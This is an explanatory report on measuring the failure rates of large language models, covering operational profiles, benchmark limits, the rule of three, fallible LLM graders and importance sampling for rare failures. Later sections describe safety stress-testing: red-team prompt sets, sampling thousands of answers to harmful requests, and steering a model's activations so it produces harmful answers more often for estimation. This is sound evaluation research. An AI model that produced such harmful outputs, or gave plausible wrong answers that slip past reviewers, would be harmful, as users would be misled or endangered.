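# Large language model reliability: whether research can catch up with deployment

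## What reliability means and what the disagreement is about

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates output piece by piece, using probabilities learned from text. Companies, hospitals, law firms and government offices use LLMs to answer questions, draft documents, write code and, increasingly, act on people's behalf. LLMs make mistakes, and the people who deploy them often don't know the error rate. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish this probability for an LLM, and whether anyone can raise it enough for work in which errors have serious consequences.

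*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works through the case of a customer-support assistant for billing disputes. The assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions, and can recommend that a human take over, but it cannot change the account. What would the company need to know before calling it reliable?

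Measuring reliability requires a unit of use and a definition of failure. Zhao's unit is a whole conversation, which ends with an answer, a handover to staff, an abandoned chat or a preset limit on length. A failure is an event in which the assistant does not do what the company requires of it. Zhao's examples of serious failures are materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, and a false report that the dispute is settled. Handovers are harder to classify. A company with a large call centre may count them as successes, while one that bought the assistant to close its call centre may not.

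Each conversation must then be checked for failures, using a procedure that engineers call the oracle. The oracle may be a human reviewer, a set of automatic checks or a second LLM, and it is sometimes wrong. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system fails, or the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour.

The company also has to know what its customers ask. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the requests and conditions that a system meets in actual use. For the simplest case, a program that always gives the same response to the same request and an oracle that never errs, profile and oracle combine into the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

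PFD = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)), summed over all requests x

Here P(x) is the frequency of request x in use, f(x) is the program's response, and O equals 1 if that response is a failure and 0 if it is not. The formula adds up the frequencies of all the requests on which the program fails. The term comes from safety engineering, where it covers only dangerous failures of a safety system, but the formula works for any definition of failure. An LLM may answer the same request well one time and badly the next, so for an LLM a probability q(x) of failing on request x replaces the 0 or 1.

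Suppose two mobile carriers run the same assistant. The figures are invented.

| Kind of dispute | Chance of failure | Share at carrier A | Share at carrier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge | 0.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Partial refund after a change of plan | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| Roaming charges abroad | 15% | 5% | 40% |

Carrier A, whose customers mostly stay at home, has a failure rate of 1.45%, while carrier B, which sells to travellers, has a rate of 6.75%. If failures are independent, carrier A has about a 48% chance of getting through fifty conversations without a failure, and carrier B has about a 3% chance. A test with equal numbers of each kind of dispute would give a failure rate of 5.8%, which is too high for carrier A and too low for carrier B.

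Real models show the same effect. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 90% the first kind would see about 87% correct, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. Nobody had measured those mixes in actual use, so the example shows how much accuracy depends on the mix of questions but doesn't give any real user's failure rate.

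### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) divides software testing by purpose into debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester looks for faults to remove, and so picks the inputs that seem most likely to cause failures. An operational tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in use and watches for failures. Zhao, who calls the second activity acceptance testing, applies the distinction to LLMs, pointing out that a test suite built to expose weaknesses does not measure how often they will appear in use.

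The gap between the two can be very large. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published estimates of how often individual faults in nine large IBM software products caused trouble. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints the figures. In every product, between 31% and 34% of the faults belonged to a class that would each show up about once in 60,000 months of running, which is 5,000 years. At the other end were faults that showed up about every 19 months, and these made up at most 1.1% of the total. For the first product in the table, the two most active classes hold 1.9% of the faults and, at the estimated rates, produce about two-thirds of the failures. The 5,000-year class holds a third of the faults and produces less than 1% of the failures. Hatton likewise reads Adams's data as showing that around 2% of faults caused most observed failures. (A set of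 slides, Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts the share of 5,000-year faults above 60%. The table gets there only if one adds the next class, whose faults appear about once in 1,600 years.)

A tester could therefore remove a hundred of the 5,000-year faults without users noticing any difference. Frankl and colleagues found the same thing in their mathematical models of testing. Neither kind of testing was better overall, but for some programs the method that was better at finding failures produced less reliable software, because the problems it found were trivial. Fault counts can even be misleading about which modules will cause trouble. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then gave almost no trouble in operation.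 Their likely explanation is that testers had worked hardest on those modules.

Most LLM benchmarks are closer to debug testing. Their makers collect difficult questions, because easy ones don't distinguish between models, and usually weight every question equally. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark might fail in 1% of help-desk conversations, while one that scores 95% might fail on 20% of a specialist's requests. Benchmark results can still be evidence about reliability if they are reweighted to match the operational profile, but only for the kinds of requests the benchmark includes.

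### What makes language models harder to assess

Describing the reliability of ordinary software already requires probabilities, even when a program always responds to the same input in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which ones will trigger the remaining faults, since known faults would be fixed. An LLM that picks its words partly by chance adds a second source of uncertainty.

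Two measures describe the second layer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k equals s^k. When s is 80%, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@k describes capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. It suits a programmer who can run five attempts and keep one that works. The billing customer gets only one attempt, and a company that handles the same dispute every day needs every attempt to succeed.

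An average success rate hides this difference. A model that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and a model that has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt both average 80%, but the first has a pass^5 of 80% and the second 33%. The first is also much easier to use, because its users can learn which 20 tasks not to give it.

A further difficulty is that an LLM isn't guaranteed to give the same answer when the same question is typed differently. A calculator's programmer can guarantee this for a sum like "17 + 25" by making the calculator ignore the spaces. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile that lists only kinds of dispute therefore leaves out how customers word them, which also affects failure. The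 experiment doesn't show how much this matters in service, because that depends on how often real users write in the formats that do badly.

Outcomes also vary in seriousness, from an awkward sentence to an unanswered question to wrong advice about a debt, and someone has to decide which ones count as failures. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao discusses, models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than their predecessors. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible, some of which human readers missed. Whether the newer models were more reliable depends on whether declining counts as a failure and on how good the oracle is.

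Conversations also violate the usual statistical assumption that tests are independent. The assistant's answer in one turn affects the question it gets in the next, and a single outdated policy document can spoil every answer given in an afternoon. Two thousand responses may therefore contain far less information than two thousand independent trials, and an analyst who ignores this will overstate the precision of the results.

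Finally, the product keeps changing. Murphy and Underwood point out in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that a customer who queries "GPT-4o" at 16:18 has no guarantee of reaching the same system at 18:16. By then the provider may have installed a newly trained model, changed the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or added a safety filter. A measured failure rate applies only to the configuration tested, and most customers cannot tell when the configuration they use has changed.

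### The two positions

Zhao argues that reliability becomes much harder to model for LLMs but keeps the same meaning. On this view, an LLM's reliability is an engineering property that people can measure and then work to raise. Under the kind of rule Zhao proposes, the company would accept this version of the billing assistant, for these customers, only if it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. If tests gave an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the assistant on that evidence, even though its true failure rate may well be low enough. The numbers are illustrative, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the whole procedure. Where records are sparse, the evidence may not support any claim about reliability.

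Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, take a similar view of agents, which are LLMs that use tools and take several steps to complete a task. They use "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency and the severity of errors. They want deployers to consider setting thresholds that an unattended agent must meet before release, much as aviation requires certification. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think an agent needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stops being an issue, and they doubt that LLM-based agents are on course to reach that. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 failures and 99.999% means 10. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

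The opposing position is that current practice is trial and error, with no theory to explain why a system works or when it will stop working. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, gives the most careful account of this position in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, though he is analysing the field more than campaigning against it. He contrasts AI with physics and chemistry, where reliable technology grew out of principled understanding. Modern AI has advanced by what he calls "alchemical" experimentation, in which researchers try things at scale and keep what scores well. He grants that deep learning has its regularities, for example that more computing power tends to improve performance. But most of these hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them, whereas the gravity that physicists measure on the ground also governs the Moon. Murphy and Underwood,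 who write as practitioners, report something similar in operations, where they say the release of a new model version is often "more an exercise in vibes than anything else".

The economist Gary Smith goes further in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, arguing that LLMs are inherently unreliable because they process patterns in words and have no way to relate those words to the world. He thinks more data and computing power will not fix this, and that human trainers cannot anticipate every prompt. His examples include the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a lawsuit that the airline lost. The cases are real, but a list of failures without the total number of uses does not show how often a user will meet one. If "inherently unreliable" means only that the failure rate can never be zero, the term also applies to most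 large programs and to human call-centre staff.

The view Nguyen describes is harder to answer. One can measure a failure rate without a theory of its causes, just as one can estimate the bias of a bent coin by tossing it. A theory adds some justification for applying that rate to untested cases. Conventional software engineering lacks that justification too. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that it was not possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Software engineers managed because they could freeze a version and, in some industries, simulate its use accurately. With LLMs, both the version and the use keep changing. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether a failure rate exists than about whether anyone can measure one that is low enough to be useful and stays accurate long enough to act on.

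### Known odds, unknown odds and the cost of a failure

Deploying an unproven system can be called gambling whether the odds of failure are known, as in roulette, or unknown, as in backing a horse on a stranger's tip. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated the two cases, using "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes him as saying that the measurable kind is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". In Knight's terms, if carrier A knows that 1.45% of its conversations fail and deploys the system anyway, it is accepting a risk. A carrier that deploys without knowing its failure rate is gambling in the strict sense of acting on unknown odds.

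Knight's reason was that known odds allow cases to be pooled. A company with 100,000 conversations a year and a failure rate of 1.45% can expect about 1,450 failures and budget for them. Knight added, in the text that Econlib reproduces, that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. A customer with one disputed bill has no other cases to pool it with, and may get a wrong answer about money owed.

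How much a failure rate matters depends on the stakes. Expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses and the cost per failure. The table compares three uses of one model that fails 2% of the time, with 100,000 uses a year in each case. The figures are again invented.

| Use | Saving per use | Cost per failure | Yearly saving | Expected yearly loss | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
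| Drafting letters that staff correct | $1 | $2 | $100,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| Settling billing disputes unaided | $3 | $60 | $300,000 | $120,000 | 5% |
| Telling patients what dose to take | $5 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $100 million | 0.01% |

The last column is the saving per use divided by the cost per failure. Buying the same model makes sense for the first use but would be reckless for the third. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output and so limits the cost of an error, from automation, where nobody reviews it.

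Older industries set their requirements by similar reasoning, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the required level should depend on how serious the consequences of failure would be. Flight-control software in civil airliners has to meet a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could have a target of one failure in a thousand demands because it has to act only when something else has already gone wrong.

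A company can sometimes justify deploying a model without knowing its exact failure rate. Suppose it knows only that the rate is between 0.1% and 10%. The letter-drafting tool pays for itself anywhere in that range and the dosing adviser loses money anywhere in it, so a better measurement would change neither decision. It could change the decision about the billing assistant, whose break-even failure rate of 5% falls inside the range. Carrier A would gain $213,000 over the year and carrier B would lose $105,000, with the same model and the same benchmark score.

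## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

The number of tests needed to check a claimed failure rate grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. A company can find out in a few weeks whether its billing assistant fails in fewer than 5% of conversations, but a hospital would need about 500 times as many tests to find out whether a dosing adviser fails in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

Suppose a program fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a run of 300 passes happens about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore conclude that either the failure rate is below 1% or something fairly unlikely has happened. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

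(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. Drug regulators use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

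| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | One person's time to check the 95% set, at two minutes a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 60 years |
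| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 600 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 6,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 60,000 years |

The last column assumes 1,700 working hours a year. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also finds that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion runs, and calls even that a favourable case because it assumes that none of them fails.

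A system must fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses satisfies a claim of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through the 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wants to allow for one failure should plan 4,700 tests from the start.

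### When the tests do show failures

Once failures appear, the tester can estimate the rate directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value. If a share p of n independent tests fail, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p. By this formula, about 400 conversations would produce the figures in Zhao's billing example, an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, about 1,000 conversations would bring the limit under the required 2.5%.

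The formula is an approximation, and it underestimates how much testing is needed when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1,400 conversations instead of 1,000. If the test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

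For rare failures, the precision of a measured rate depends mostly on how many failures the tester has seen. After 100 failures, the tester knows the rate to within about 20% either way. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 that precisely takes about 100,000 tests, far more than the 3,000 needed to show that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000.

### Life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with the target for airliners of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

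In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a test would take. The two NASA engineers considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in ten billion hours on average. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and one failure would leave a very wide margin of error. (Makers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic in miles.)

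Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Using several separately written versions doesn't reduce the testing needed either, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much.

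Testing faster than real time is the shortcut that matters most for LLMs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. LLM assistants are closer to the slow system, since a company can run thousands of test conversations at once without waiting for customers. But another of their reservations applies fully to LLMs: somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

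Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long clean run allows one to predict. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no idea of its failure rate λ, treating every value as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so the run makes high rates less plausible by that factor. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the rates that remain plausible gives

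P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half, so an assistant that has completed 10,000 conversations without a failure has even odds of completing the next 10,000 without one. The chance is 99% only for about the next 100 conversations.

An observer with good reasons for optimism can predict a longer period without failure, but the prediction then depends mostly on those reasons rather than on the testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that after 1,000 hours of testing, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have expected nearly that many before testing began. They also doubt that a good development method could justify such a belief. If a method has produced an adequate system ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh system an 11 in 12 chance of being adequate.

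In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that their basic message was still valid after twenty years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the oracle were trustworthy. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and they now wanted every claimed rate to come with a stated level of confidence.

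### Combining tests with prior evidence

The Sizewell B reactor shows why confidence in a claimed failure rate matters. Its shutdown software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one failure in 1,000 after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to formalise such judgements mathematically.

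They consider an expert who will commit to only one statement, for example "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.05%". A cautious analyst assumes the worst on both sides. If the expert is right, the rate is exactly 0.05%, and if the expert is wrong, the program fails every time. With a claimed rate y and a doubt x, the chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

y(1 − x) + x

which is about 1.05% here. Almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt. Testing helps quickly, because a program that always fails cannot pass even one test. After 50 clean demands, the worst case falls to 0.057%.

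On their own, those 50 demands would support a limit of only about 6%. The rest comes from the expert's initial confidence, and an expert who began 90% sure could claim only 0.13% after the same run. Further testing cannot push the limit below the original 0.05% unless the expert gives some probability to the program having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a short, simple program, but hardly for an LLM. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case chance that future operation will be free of failures. The mathematics could be applied to LLMs today, but it is not clear what would justify the initial 99% confidence. Without a theory of when a model fails, the best candidate is probably the record of a very similar model in very similar use.

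### Where LLM testing breaks the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use and are independent of each other, that the oracle judges each output correctly, and that the system doesn't change. LLM testing can violate all four assumptions at once.

Tests can miss failures if they don't match the requests customers make. Suppose an assistant passes 3,000 tests, but the test set leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of customer requests. The 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for the other 99%. The assistant might fail on every request of the missing kind, so the overall limit is about 1.1%. Even a million more tests from the same set would not bring that limit below 1%.

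**Dependent tests.** Many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text may get them all wrong. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Similarly, asking each of 300 questions ten times does not give 3,000 independent tests.

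Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject this kind of inference for most software. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. The 3/n rule holds for a single copy, since one failure in 35,000 hours is within the limit of one in 11,700. It fails for a thousand copies, which would together run for 35 million hours without failing, enough to claim less than one failure in 11 million hours, and then all fail on the same day. LLM conversations that share a model and a policy document can fail together in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to make a conservative claim that accounts for doubt about independence,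 and warn that in the worst case ignoring even slight correlation leads to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

**A fallible grader.** Suppose an assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations, and the LLM that grades it catches every failure but also wrongly fails 0.5% of correct outputs. In 10,000 conversations there are 10 real failures and about 50 false alarms, so the grader reports a failure rate of 0.6%, six times the true one. In general,

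reported rate = s · r + f · (1 − r)

where r is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the grader catches and f is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from examples that people have labelled, and then solving for r:

r = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With the exact values, this recovers 0.1%. But if the tester takes f to be 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the estimate falls to 0.05%, half the true rate. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 outputs that people have labeled correct. Having a person reread the 60 conversations that the grader marked as failures is far less work, and it removes the false alarms.

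Rereading the failures a grader flags does not reveal the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that LLM judges of agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a judge catches a fifth of individual failures, which is a slightly different measure, 3,000 clean verdicts limit the failure rate to 0.5% rather than 0.1%. If nobody has measured what share of failures the judge catches, the verdicts set no limit. Correcting for a weak judge also magnifies statistical noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology in which the corrected figure could have a larger average error than the raw one.

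Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat a critical program as new after any repair and count only the failure-free running since then, because nobody can put an upper limit on the harm a bad repair might do. Replacing or retraining an LLM is a much larger change than a repair. Suppose a company handles 500 conversations a day and its provider replaces the model every 90 days. Even if the company checks every conversation and finds no failures, it will have only 45,000 conversations before each replacement, enough to claim a failure rate of at most one in 15,000. Claiming one in 100,000 would take 600 days. The company can run extra tests before release, but these must imitate real customers.

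### Uses that need only modest rates

Many uses don't need such low rates. The billing assistant in the earlier example breaks even at a failure rate of 5%. If carrier A checks 1,000 representative conversations and finds failures at its true rate of 1.45%, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and it can go ahead. Carrier B, with a rate of 6.75%, gets an interval from 5.2% to 8.3% and should not go ahead. At two minutes per conversation, the checking takes one person about 33 hours, which is little enough work to repeat for each new model. If the conversations were not independent, both intervals would be wider, and carrier B might need to check a few thousand conversations. The letter-drafting tool, with a break-even rate of 50%, needs hardly any testing.

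Safety tests show the same split between common and rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, one widely used set, has 520 prompts, so a test with no harmful answers limits the rate of such answers to 0.57% on similar prompts. The same result barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

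The dosing adviser, with its break-even rate of 0.01%, is near the limit of ordinary testing. It needs 30,000 failure-free cases. At five minutes a case, a clinician would spend 2,500 hours checking them and would have to repeat the work for each new version. For much lower rates, testers need methods other than counting failures in representative use. For example, they can use importance sampling, which tests failure-prone requests more often and reweights the results, or extrapolate from the most extreme outcomes they have seen.

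## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A tester who cannot run hundreds of thousands of representative tests can try to learn more from each one. They can use importance sampling, which involves choosing requests that are likely to fail, or extrapolation, which involves measuring how close each request comes to causing a failure.

### Failures cluster on particular inputs

Importance sampling saves effort only if some inputs cause failures much more often than others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on school arithmetic problems were strongly clustered. They turned nine word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. One asks for the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish as a percentage of the fish's length. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, all with known answers.

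The researchers tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem K times, and the researchers graded its most common answer, counting a tie as a failure. Voting removes one-off errors and leaves the ones a model makes repeatedly.

For three pairs of model and template, one value in one blank accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. With gpt-oss-20b, the value was the fraction 2/7. When asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, the model answered 12 instead of 24. Gemini failed when an area was 35, because it got 35 × 43 wrong. Qwen failed when a recipe had one part water, because it unnecessarily converted cups into teaspoons. Some other pairs showed much weaker clustering.

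### Importance sampling

Suppose that 1% of a billing assistant's customers have an unusual tariff, and that the assistant fails in 5% of their conversations and hardly ever in anyone else's. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.05%. Ten thousand representative tests would produce about five failures, too few for a precise estimate. If the tester draws half of the tests from customers with the unusual tariff, the same number of tests would produce about 250 failures. The tariff is now 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure should count as 1/50. That gives 250/50 = 5 failures in 10,000, or 0.05% again, but the standard error falls from about 45% of the estimate to about 6%.

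In general, if the tester draws N requests z₁ to z_N from a test distribution Q, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and P is the operational profile. The estimate is right on average for any Q that could draw every request that can fail, but its precision depends on Q. The ideal Q would draw only failing requests, in proportion to their frequency in use, but choosing it would require already knowing the failure rate.

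Kim and colleagues approximate the ideal Q with the cross-entropy method, which learns from failures as they appear:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q. For each blank, work out what share of the weighted failures had each value.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave Q alone.
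5. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
6. Mix some of the original distribution back into Q and use the result for the estimate.

The last step limits the error if the search missed something. With a 10% mix, P/Q cannot exceed 10, so no failure counts for more than ten ordinary ones.

On the template where Gemini struggled with 35, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for the same precision, but the median saving was 4.6-fold across the 17 model-template pairs tested with the largest votes and a 10% mix. Savings also depended on how many answers were put to a vote. Gemini's saving was 156-fold with 16 answers per problem, less than threefold with eight, and almost nothing with four. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting, which is how most customers use an LLM.

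The researchers had already run every version of every problem at least 16 times, and they sampled from these stored answers. This let them check that the estimates were right, but a tester who can run every input doesn't need to sample. The method would be most useful for much larger sets of inputs, where nobody has yet shown that it works.

Still, the experiment shows that models with similar benchmark scores can have quite different failure rates. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference, though both were more than 99.9% accurate. A test of 1,000 questions would have had a 42% chance of showing no failures from either model. Such a test can also miss larger gaps, such as the hundredfold difference in failure rate between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

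The method requires an answer key and a list of the possible inputs with their frequencies. Testers have both for arithmetic templates but neither for customers' messages. A carrier could make a template with blanks for the kind of dispute, the tariff and the customer's language, write conversations to fit it, and have staff check the answers, but the estimate would apply only to conversations like those.

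The search can also miss a cluster of failures. In the tariff example, one failure among the other customers would count as much as 99 failures on the unusual tariff and would raise the estimate from 0.05% to 0.07%. If a second cluster exists but the test never finds it, the estimate will be too low even though its standard error is small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term "under-coverage" for this problem, which can make the estimate unstable or useless even when the test produces many failures.

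### Asking the same question many times

Because an LLM's answers vary, a tester can also sample many answers to one request. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 safety-test prompts to four models. With three answers per prompt, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a few pairs produced most of the failures. Broadwater then collected 20 to 100 answers per prompt at each randomness setting. With this larger sample, models that had scored similarly on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

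Repeating each prompt many times helps expose prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three tries and less than a 1% chance of passing 100. Repetition is less useful for measuring the overall failure rate. Broadwater reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of answers, but if answers are independent, three per prompt should give the same overall rate on average as 100. Only the number of prompts that have failed at least once has to rise. With a fixed budget, a tester can estimate the overall rate better by adding prompts than by repeating each one more often.

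In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The second figure depends heavily on the LLM that graded the answers. Even if every answer were safe, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests.

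To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and flattery, though on only 20 questions each.

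Estimating failure rates with an altered version of the model requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial models don't have. This method also estimates the probability of failure for only one wording of a request at a time, and innocent rewordings sometimes changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to the half-written answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

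### Estimating without seeing a failure

Importance sampling still has to find some failures. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) argued that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and called for methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without first finding an input that causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on a narrow version of the problem, which was to estimate how often a particular rare word would be a model's top choice, given artificially generated prompts.

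*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces them, and so estimates their probability as zero. The paper instead splits a rare event into a series of more common stages. If one case in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. Each stage is common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, provided that the tester can score how close a case is to failing.

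Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, use such a score to extrapolate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if every answer in the test was fine, because a query with a one in 1,000 chance of a bad answer is closer to failure than one with a one in a billion chance.

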